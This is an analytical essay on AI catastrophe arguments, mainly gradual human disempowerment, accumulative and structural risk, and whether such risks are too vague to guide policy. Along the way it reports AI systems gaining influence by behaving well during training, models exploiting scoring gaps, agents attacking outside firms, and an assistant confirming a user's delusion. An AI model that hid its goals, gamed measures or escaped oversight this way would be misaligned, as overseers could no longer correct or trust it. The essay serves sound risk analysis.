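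Naming a survival story does force a sceptic to be specific about what they are claiming and which observations would count against it. LeCun thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but that supports a technical plateau only if no other method reaches it either, which he does not claim. Barnett and colleagues rely on alignment and oversight improving through trial and error, so new failures of control should worry them more than new gains in ability.

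## Judging harm that builds up through many small causes

Yudkowsky and Soares predict an outcome without giving a path to it. Example C is the gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over work and decisions. People can, by contrast, describe how this loss would happen, but they can't point to one event that would cause it or one person who could prevent it.

### A diffuse path is not an unknown path

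Greenhouse gases are an example of a diffuse cause. Cancelling one car journey makes no detectable difference to the climate, but all the journeys, power stations and farms together warm the Earth by a mechanism that physicists understand well. Scientists cannot trace the damage to one driver, but they don't need to, because they can measure the total and test the mechanism. Kasirzadeh also uses this comparison for harms from AI.

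A path is unknown when nobody can describe its steps. The claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win gives a reader no steps to check. In example C, by contrast, a reader can ask whether firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Chin draws this kind of path as a flowchart in which capable AI spreads through the economy, people lose the jobs that support them, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. A sceptic can dispute each arrow, for instance by arguing that people without jobs might live on dividends or state payments.

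"Nobody has identified a path" is therefore a poor objection to example C. A better objection is that some step is too weak, or that something would counteract the harm. A path can also begin with many small causes and have an unknown final stage. Accounts of gradual harm usually explain how people would begin to lose influence much more clearly than why they could never regain it.

### Structural risk and "What failure looks like"

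Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the system or the system malfunctioned. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. Risk that arises this way is called structural risk.

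One of their examples is the European railways of 1914. The timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent account this helped cause the First World War. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes their part in the war.

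Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest asking whether the danger would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If it would have stayed about the same, the cause lies mostly in the structure. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

A diffuse causal path can contain acts for which somebody is responsible. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, but that isn't always the case. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, its sensors had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than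 its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The engineers made an identifiable decision, which the pressure made more likely.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) applied similar thinking to a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from the goals people actually have. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue whatever can be measured, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well.

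In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice the bad results and improve the measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to correct without AI, and the AI that does the correcting is also pursuing something measurable. People do get richer for a while, so experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone recognises the failure.

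The second half of Christiano's account is closer to example B. In it, some AI systems come to seek influence, and training does not remove them because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail together, and people cannot recover control. Christiano concedes that any precise description of the catastrophe is very unlikely to be right, and he relies on a general tendency instead of a particular sequence of events.

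There is now good evidence for part of that tendency, since AI models often exploit the gap between a score and the task it is meant to measure. But developers who read the program can usually tell when a model has cheated on a programming test. Experiments on single models provide little evidence about whether a whole government could lose track of the difference between safety and reported safety.

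### How separate harms could weaken a society

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative paths to catastrophe. A decisive path runs through one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On an accumulative path, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

She uses systems analysis, which treats society as a set of connected parts and follows a disturbance from one part to another. The analysis has four stages:

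1. Something goes wrong locally, such as an error in one widely used model.
2. The effects spread through connections, as when other automated systems act on the faulty output.
3. The effects feed on each other. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. Past some threshold, a small further disturbance changes the whole system abruptly.

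A decisive path starts with a disturbance caused by a single AI system whose influence reaches nearly everything. On an accumulative path, many AI systems each damage a few parts of society, and the damage combines.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices give criminals a way into other networks, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distrusted and divided to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

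A calculation with invented figures shows how such harms could combine. Suppose a healthy society has a 1% chance each year of a shock too large for it to absorb. Suppose each of five harms reduces the largest shock the society can absorb by 15%, and that halving this capacity makes an overwhelming shock four times as likely.

| Harms present | Remaining capacity to absorb shocks | Chance per year of an overwhelming shock |
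|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0% |
| One | 85% | 1.4% |
| Four | 52% | 3.7% |
| Five | 44% | 5.1% |

Someone who studied each harm alone would find that it added only about 0.4 percentage points. Adding up the results for all five would give 2.9%, well below the 5.1% in the table. Yet removing any one of the five harms would cut that 5.1% by more than a quarter. Nobody could identify one harm as the cause, but work on any of them would reduce the risk.

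The calculation shows only that the idea is coherent. It assumes that the harms multiply and that nobody repairs the damage, and Kasirzadeh has no measurements of either. She recommends computer simulations of the interactions and acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to recognise an approaching threshold.

Her scenario also makes it hard to judge how much the accumulated harms matter, because the trigger is so large. She says that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. To show that the earlier harms matter, an analyst would have to compare the same attack in both societies and explain why only the weakened one never recovers.

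### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path to catastrophe that requires neither a collapse nor an AI system that seeks power. They start by asking why economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.

Institutions serve human interests partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions have always needed people to function, though this is less visible.

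- In the economy, firms need workers, and workers spend their wages. American consumers account for about 70% of their country's GDP, and pay for labour has been close to 60% of GDP for more than a century. Firms make things people want largely because people have money from work.
- Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who mistreats the population too badly may find that the police refuse orders or that the army stands aside during a revolt.
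- In culture, ideas need people to spread them. An ideology that destroyed its followers would tend to disappear along with them. Tom Davidson, who has published rough notes on the paper as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, considers this a great point.

AI then reduces the need for people. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster rival. AI workers are cheap to copy and require no minimum wage or social security contributions. This shift can begin before the technology is ready. A student who expects AI to do translation in five years has little reason to train as a translator, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to use AI.

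Institutions would then lose a reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes from their citizens and can become less responsive to those citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive, and an automated police force would not refuse orders. Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* summarizes a related work by Drago and Laine as saying that states and companies that don't need people won't care about them.

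#### How the pressures reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to correct another can move the problem into the system doing the correcting. If AI took most jobs, for example, voters could demand that the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. If people asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the state would gain power over what they read.

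A company that profits from replacing workers can also spend some of the profit on lobbying for weaker rules and on advertising that makes the change seem normal. Tobacco companies used both tactics for decades. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect that a loss of human influence in one system will tend to spread to the others, without anyone planning it.

#### How well the steps hold up

The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is plausible but incomplete. Slaveholding economies depended heavily on enslaved people but gave them almost no influence, so being needed isn't enough. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but have considerable political influence, so being needed isn't always necessary either. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The last two examples suggest that laws and habits can preserve people's influence after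 the original reason for it weakens.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer that none of these examples completely removes dependence on people. Norway still needs human teachers, soldiers and judges, and the officials who pay pensions expect to grow old themselves. That reply is fair, but it means history contains no case of the situation they fear. Their evidence comes from partial losses of dependence, and they extend it to an almost complete one.

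### What researchers have measured

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define an interaction as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values.

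One AI model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three dangers. A conversation counted as severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The ratings mostly describe potential rather than actual harm, because it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values.

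The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and actual distortion of actions in 0.018% (about 270).

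These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Two further findings suggest that the problem may not correct itself. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, though this may partly reflect a change in the kinds of people who submit ratings. Users also gave these potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models to win approval may encourage some of the harmful behaviour.

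Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, since a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to tell it. The severity ratings could also be too high. The rating model came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but it could still make mistakes at the boundary of "severe", and a few would matter because the outcome is so rare. If the model wrongly rated one in 5,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the 0.076%.

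The study gives direct evidence about one part of example C, people coming to rely on advice they don't check, but very little about institutions. Its definition deliberately excludes lost skills that a person doesn't need for sound beliefs or actions, so it would not count an office worker who gets good advice from AI while forgetting how to do the job. A company could also replace an entire department with AI without any conversation that the study would classify as disempowering. The measured rates were lowest in technical work, although the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about work.

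Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. They hypothesize that if those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully, competition will spread the distortion. Their data do not test this. Two of the researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped propose the idea of gradual disempowerment.

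### Whether people would notice and correct course

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In his view, they include the feedback that speeds up the slide but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People form unions, vote out governments and refuse to use products. They also act on what they expect to happen. Customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and workers who believe AI will take their jobs may strike or demand a ban before any jobs are lost.

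The criticism is partly right. In the calculation above, if people repaired half the damage from each of the five harms, the yearly chance of an overwhelming shock would be 2.2% instead of 5.1%, which would remove about 70% of the added risk. An account that ignores correction can therefore badly overstate the risk even if every harm in it is real.

But Jedlička overstates how completely the others leave it out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues describe how societies slowly learned to resist spam and online propaganda, and they worry that AI will change culture faster than people can learn. They also doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, because a country that limited AI could fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, so even a government that understood the danger might not act alone.

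The strength of that reply depends on whether countries can cooperate, which they sometimes do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That damage also built up through many small causes. But manufacturers found affordable substitutes for those chemicals, and giving up AI labour could cost far more.

Correction also has to come in time. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared widespread delegation to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. He argued that once such a workforce runs most of the world's activity, people have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from reversing the change. This makes early correction more valuable than late correction, but it doesn't show that early correction will fail.

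Jedlička thinks the conflicts people start because they expect powerful AI could be among the most serious disruptions, and he does not conclude that the future is safe. His argument is a reason to think that a smooth decline is less likely, but not that the total risk is smaller.

### AI systems that serve their users

Another objection is that people will have AI systems of their own. If everyone had a loyal and capable assistant, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them resist. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* disputes that the problem would remain after technical success, and brings up corrigibility, an AI system's acceptance of correction from people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests.

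They answer that each AI system can do exactly what its user wants while people as a group lose influence. A manager's assistant may correctly advise that replacing the staff would save the company. The staff have assistants too, but good advice doesn't give them power over the decision.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows a small version of this. In a simulation, an AI assistant helped one user in a space shared with a second person. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the second person's ability to act in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, although it had no harmful intent. Similarly, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage, so design could reduce the problem. Because the people were simulated, the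 percentages do not estimate how often this happens in real offices.

Loyal AI could also serve a few people much better than everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that whoever controlled an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity could use it to take over, even if the AI followed its owners' wishes perfectly. Sharma and colleagues' finding about approval ratings is another reason for doubt, because people may prefer an assistant that agrees with them to one that warns them.

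The objection would succeed if people had assistants of similar quality, used them to act together, and still had votes or property to bargain with. Better AI could help people act together, but the other two conditions depend mainly on law and on who owns the technology.

### Comparisons with earlier technologies

Steam engines, electricity and computers all destroyed jobs and shifted power, but most people ended up better off. Someone in 1800 could have correctly described the "gradual disempowerment" of weavers, but would have been wrong to conclude that the same was happening to humanity as a whole.

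Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody must decide what to calculate. AI may eventually do both. Their argument therefore depends on systems that can replace people in nearly all work, and is only as strong as the case that current techniques, or their successors, will produce such systems. If LeCun is right about the limits of language models, people would keep many roles for longer and institutions would still need them.

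In a podcast episode by Robert Wilbin, Duvenaud offers another historical comparison. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the wealth it created went to others. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. The comparison supports the claim that a group can lose control while it still owns a great deal. But the aristocrats and kings lost power to other people, and many of their descendants live comfortably, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that such a loss ends in catastrophe.

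### Whether the endpoint is a catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous but control a shrinking part of the world. If the economy grew tenfold while total human income doubled, people would be twice as rich, but their share of the economy would fall to a fifth of its previous level. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

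The absolute version is clearly catastrophic, but it also requires that people lose their property or see its value fall far behind the price of necessities, and that governments fail to help them. The relative version needs fewer steps and is easier to believe. Whether it is a catastrophe depends partly on values. If the loss were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. It might not involve any deaths, so rules that count casualties or economic damage could miss it.

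Some people would accept a comfortable life without control. They would be relying on institutions to keep treating them well when those institutions no longer had to, so the relative version could turn into the absolute one. How likely that is depends on how long laws and habits last once institutions stop depending on people. Norway is mildly encouraging because its laws and habits have lasted through a few decades of oil revenue, but that is a short time compared with "permanently".

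Kasirzadeh faces a similar objection, that humanity recovered after past civilisations collapsed. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and notes how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This gives a reason to think a collapse could be global, but not that people could never rebuild.

### What could be checked in the next few years

Kulveit and colleagues propose many measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that it is hard to know what level of each would be alarming. Laws can grow more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and a society where AI writes most advertisements may have lost nothing important. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which considers the same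 problem in armed forces, calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests that studies over time might then detect it early.

The most useful observations for example C are those that could provide evidence against the claimed mechanism. The table gives one for every step except the last.

| Step in example C | Observation | Result that would count against the step |
|---|---|---|
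| Firms delegate decisions to AI because their rivals do | Compare similar firms that keep and drop human approval of major decisions | Firms that keep it do equally well for several years |
| Work provides a smaller share of people's income | Track labour's share of GDP where firms use AI heavily | The share stays near its long-run level as AI does much more of the work |
| Officials stop checking a model's rankings | Add test applications with known errors and count how many the officials catch | They catch as many after three years as at the start |
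| Managers come to depend on AI advice | Have the same managers make some decisions without AI each year | Their unaided decisions do not get worse |
| Organisations cannot take decisions back | Record attempts to return delegated tasks to people | Most attempts succeed at modest cost |
| Governments respond less to citizens they do not need | Compare countries as taxes on wages become less important | Probably too slow to check in a few years |
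| The loss of influence becomes permanent | None available in advance | Cannot be checked in a few years |

Some easier measurements would mislead. Wages are a poor early warning because, in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, they rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion. The number of times officials overrule an AI model is also hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that they have stopped paying attention or that the model is usually right. Test applications with known errors can show which explanation is correct.

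The first row matters most, because competition drives everything in the rows after it. If firms and ministries could keep people in charge without much disadvantage, they could stop the process whenever they wanted. Otherwise, the fifth row would be the most informative. If an airline or a tax office tried to return a task to its staff and found that nobody left knew how to do it, that would be a small, observable case of the irreversibility that the larger argument depends on.

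## Testing whether a risk is too vague to guide decisions

Nobody can check in advance whether a gradual loss of human influence would be permanent, or whether escaped AI agents could cause mass death. Critics conclude that such warnings are too vague to act on.

The objection that a risk is too vague can hold even if the danger is real. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that AI might destroy civilisation. She asks how likely that is, and he gives a number he can't justify. She asks what would change his mind, and he can't think of anything. She asks what to do, and his warning could support banning AI, racing to build it first, or doing nothing. Meanwhile, other departments want her money to address harms they can document. If the adviser has no better answers, she has no reason to change any decision, even if he is right.

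The objection therefore contains four charges against a claim about risk: nobody can justify a probability for it, no observation could count against it, it favours no particular action, and it draws effort away from harms that people understand. One of these charges can be true of a claim even if the others are not.

It also matters whether the vague part is the path to the harm, the harm itself or the remedy. People who call an AI risk vague usually mean the path, but a vague harm or remedy is a bigger obstacle to a decision. Officials in a city on a fault line don't know where or when the next earthquake will start, but they know what earthquakes do to buildings and which building rules help, so only the path is vague. "AI will erode what makes us human" describes a harm so vague that people could argue forever about whether it had happened. Example C, the gradual loss of human influence,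 has a fairly clear path, but it is much less clear what a government should do about it.

### Whether anyone can justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on forecasts of extinction from AI. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic:

- Past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction from AI has no similar cases, and neither the extinction of animal species nor the industrial revolution tells us whether people could lose control of a superintelligence.
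- Theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
- Personal judgement, which a forecaster can support only with a good record on other questions.

Forecasts based on judgement vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, was 0.38%.

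Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record wouldn't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports a figure below 1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably using a common scoring rule.

This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the figure depends on mixing rare events with common ones. A more direct check would use 300 unrelated events that the cautious forecaster rated at 1% each. If her ratings were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the events happened, so if none did, that would suggest she was exaggerating. This check works for coups or bank failures, but it provides little evidence about extinction from AI, since skill at predicting coups may not carry over.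 Narayanan and Kapoor's point about past cases still holds for extinction.

They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. They therefore look only for biases that would make estimates too high, such as the possibility that people who already fear extinction from AI are more inclined to take up forecasting. Requiring such a justification is fair when someone wants to forbid the open release of AI models, but too demanding when someone wants to fund research, which restricts nobody.

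#### When an unreliable number is good enough

Showing that an estimate of 3% is unreliable does not make zero a reliable estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting under the essay wrote that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

A break-even calculation shows when uncertainty about the chance of a catastrophe matters to a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a government will spend up to $10 million to save a life, and some measure would cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth. If the measure costs $100 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance is above one in 100,000. If it costs $1 trillion, the chance must exceed 10%. Someone who can say only that the chance lies between 0.01% and 12% can justify buying the measure at the lower price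 but can't tell whether it is worth the higher one. The tenth is also a guess, and if the measure had no effect, it would not be worth buying at any price.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through society, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They call the danger from a misaligned superintelligence speculative, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero. Pandemics, by contrast, are known to happen, and the uncertainty is about when and how badly. This distinction is useful, but a single causal path can involve both kinds of uncertainty. We now know that AI agents sometimes attack outside companies, but not whether they could ever stay out of human control.

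#### The highest numbers for the least understood dangers

The philosopher David Thorstad complains of a "regression to the inscrutable", in which concern about extinction moves from dangers scientists can study well to ones they can't. The estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) fit this description. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in a million from an asteroid or comet, one in 10,000 from a supervolcano, and one in ten from AI. A skeptical reader may wonder whether the AI estimate is high because nobody can check it.

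Estimates of the risk from AI could also reasonably be higher than those for natural risks even if every forecaster were unbiased. Humans have lived alongside asteroids and volcanoes for roughly 3,000 centuries. If these had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving so long would have been less than one in a trillion, so the natural risk is almost certainly far lower. A new technology has no such record, so its risk is harder to assess and possibly greater. But the lack of a record gives no reason to prefer an estimate of one in ten to one in a thousand.

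### Whether any observation could count against the claim

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, review the academic literature on AI and existential risk. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and examined the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. They conclude that this literature describes futures that "can neither be proven or disproven".

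Their examples show how a claim becomes untestable. Many of the papers define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, which have no agreed test. Others start with ordinary AI and switch without warning to "artificial general intelligence", which they don't define clearly. Almost none discuss the chips, electricity, money and politics that any such system would depend on. Some still give precise numbers, such as one paper's estimate that building AI from language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%.

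Bareis and colleagues turn these complaints into questions for readers. They ask, for instance, what would prove that people had lost control, whether the writer considers who owns the infrastructure, and whether the writer has a financial or political interest in raising the alarm. Such an interest is a good reason to check a claim carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The review convincingly criticizes those 81 papers, but it doesn't support the further conclusion that the futures they describe are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Its search also ended before the incidents of July 2026 and the experiments on emergent misalignment and reward hacking, and it excluded preprints and company reports, where much of the experimental work on AI first appears.

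One paper in the sample suggests that the charge of vagueness is too broad. In it, Thorstad argues against the "singularity hypothesis", the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. He points to slowing hardware growth and diminishing returns from research, and argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Hardware growth and research productivity can both be measured. If they can count against the hypothesis, then it can be tested, although a claim about the far end of the acceleration could not be.

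#### Turning a vague term into an observation

Grace (2022) uses a practical method in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describing what the world might look like if each gap she finds in the standard argument for AI risk were important.

One gap in the standard argument is the vague term "goal-directed". The argument is that companies will want goal-directed systems and that such systems will try to control everything. Grace replies that the term may have a different meaning in each claim. A system that always picks whatever best serves one fixed goal has a reason to seize every resource. But a system can also push towards a goal in many ordinary situations without seizing every opportunity. It might plan for Walmart's profits much as a manager would, and never consider taking over the world to raise them. If most AI systems are like this, she expects a future in which many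 of them pursue various goals and "rarely do anything shocking".

Another gap is that even if market forces push towards goal-directed systems, the push may be too weak to cause a disaster. Grace describes a scenario in which most demand is for systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Many other systems act loosely like agents but cause little trouble, and the few that are at least as goal-directed as humans make up a small part of the economy.

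By 2026, there was some evidence on both gaps. Companies sell agents widely, which counts somewhat against her picture of demand, though that picture allows for many loosely agent-like systems. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit an orderly world in which agents behave like managers. But the agents that gave up their own runs to help others don't fit the idea of a system that relentlessly maximises its own score.

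Grace's descriptions are loose enough that two people could still argue about whether an event was "shocking". It would be better for them to agree beforehand on a number, such as the share of long tasks in which agents leave their permitted area. Even so, her method allows evidence to count for or against the vague claim. Someone who believes in a catastrophe that gives no warning at all can't use the method, and the charge of vagueness is correct for that belief.

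### Whether the claim favours one action over another

Dubber and Lazar accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they complain that writers on loss of control show that terrible outcomes are conceivable, without "furnishing action-relevant guidance". They argue that such accounts leave readers free to conclude that society can wait for clearer signs. They direct this criticism at Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual loss of control and at older arguments about superintelligence.

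Their own scenario, in which a state builds an autonomous cyber weapon and loses control of it, leads to specific measures. Governments should keep such weapons away from rogue actors, research ways to disable one that escapes, and give power and water systems backups that work without computers. The comparison supports them, since it is easier to choose a measure when a scenario specifies the attacker and the target.

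However, they overstate the case against the others. By their own description, Bostrom's argument supports putting strong controls in place before anyone builds a superintelligence. That is guidance, even if it leaves open which controls to use. Whether society can safely wait also depends on how soon clear signs would appear and how long a response would take, and a vague account of the danger leaves both unknown.

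#### Hansson's tests for bare possibilities

The philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility arguments" for arguments that rest only on the fact that something could happen. In *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), he gives the example of a bridge between Sweden and Denmark. Building it might lead to nuclear war through some chain of events that nobody can foresee, but so might not building it. If there is no reason to think either chain is more likely, the possibility of war is no reason for or against building the bridge.

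Hansson turned this into two symmetry tests in later work, including *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004). An argument fails the test of opposite effects if the same action could just as plausibly have the opposite result. It fails the test of alternative causes if the feared result could just as plausibly follow from choosing differently. An argument that fails either test gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

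If an argument passes, Hansson looks at other features that make an uncertain danger more serious. The first is novelty. Physicists once worried that a powerful particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, but were reassured because cosmic rays had always hit the planet with equal or greater energy. The second is a lack of limits in space and time, as with a chemical that spreads everywhere and doesn't break down. The third is interference with a complex system, such as the climate, whose balance people may be unable to restore.

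Advanced AI agents have the first feature because nothing like them has existed before. They have the second to some degree, because software can be copied across borders within minutes, though the computers that run a large model stay in known places. Example C has the third if economies and governments depend on a balance of influence that would be hard to rebuild.

The symmetry tests give different results for different actions. Suppose someone argues for halting all AI development because AI might destroy humanity. An opponent can reply that AI might also save humanity from a pandemic. If both are bare possibilities, they cancel out. Now suppose someone proposes that developers monitor agents during internal tests. An opponent would need a comparably plausible story in which monitoring causes a catastrophe, and nobody seems to have one. The same uncertain danger can therefore justify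 monitoring without justifying a halt. Supporters of a halt need evidence that the danger is more likely than the benefit they would lose.

Another reader, commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, notes that an estimate of the danger from an asteroid can leave out human action because the asteroid comes anyway, whereas AI wouldn't exist without human action. Forecasters of AI risk must therefore assume something about how hard developers will work on safety, and companies do some of that work simply to make a usable product. An analyst can still use probabilities to compare two stated policies, such as the same company with and without better monitoring, so the reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But if a figure for "the risk from AI" doesn't specify what people will do about it, a minister can't use it to judge how much difference her action would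 make.

### When the comparison with Pascal's mugging fits

Critics often say that arguments about AI risk persuade people only because the stakes are so large. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies believing in God. Nick Bostrom presented a modern variation, Pascal's mugging, as a dialogue in 2009. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back much more the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in a billion, a promise of a trillion happy days is worth a thousand days on average, and Pascal should apparently hand over the wallet.

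Narayanan and Kapoor see this reasoning in the claim that extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives. If there were 10^50 possible future people, a reduction in risk of one part in 10^30 would be worth 10^20 lives, more than ten billion times the number of people now alive. This reasoning could justify any action, including two that contradict each other.

According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad thinks leading models inflate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. One reason is that humanity faces risk in later centuries too. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely raises the average to five. The gain would also be one century if the risk were 1% per century. The value of reducing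 risk now becomes astronomical only if later centuries are far safer than this one, which Thorstad rejects and many of his opponents defend.

The case for acting on AI risk doesn't have to count future generations. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38% were right, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save, on average, about three million people alive today. Governments routinely spend money on smaller dangers. The comparison with the mugging therefore doesn't fit this argument, provided there is evidence for a probability of roughly this size.

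The comparison to Pascal's mugging fits better when the probability has no support and does not respond to evidence. Pascal refuses only because he thinks the mugger is unlikely to deliver, and the mugger responds by offering a bigger prize, without giving him any reason to raise his estimate. An advocate who answers every doubt about the causal path by pointing to the number of future people does the same. So does someone who says that the chance "can't be zero" and then asks for a trillion dollars. A reader can test for this by holding the stakes fixed and asking what the advocate would say to a person who thinks the probability is a thousand times lower.

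### Whether the claim draws effort from known harms

The political scientist Milton Mueller makes this charge in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* whose subtitle calls the idea an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". According to a summary by his university, Georgia Tech, he argues that nobody agrees on what general intelligence means, and that AI pursues goals people give it. His example is a program in a boat-racing game that circled the course to collect points instead of finishing the race, because of a fault in its reward that programmers could correct. He also argues that an AI system would need robots, power and maintenance to escape human control. He wants policymakers to assign different uses of AI to different bodies, with copyright law covering the collection of training data and the US Food and Drug Administration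 overseeing AI in medicine.

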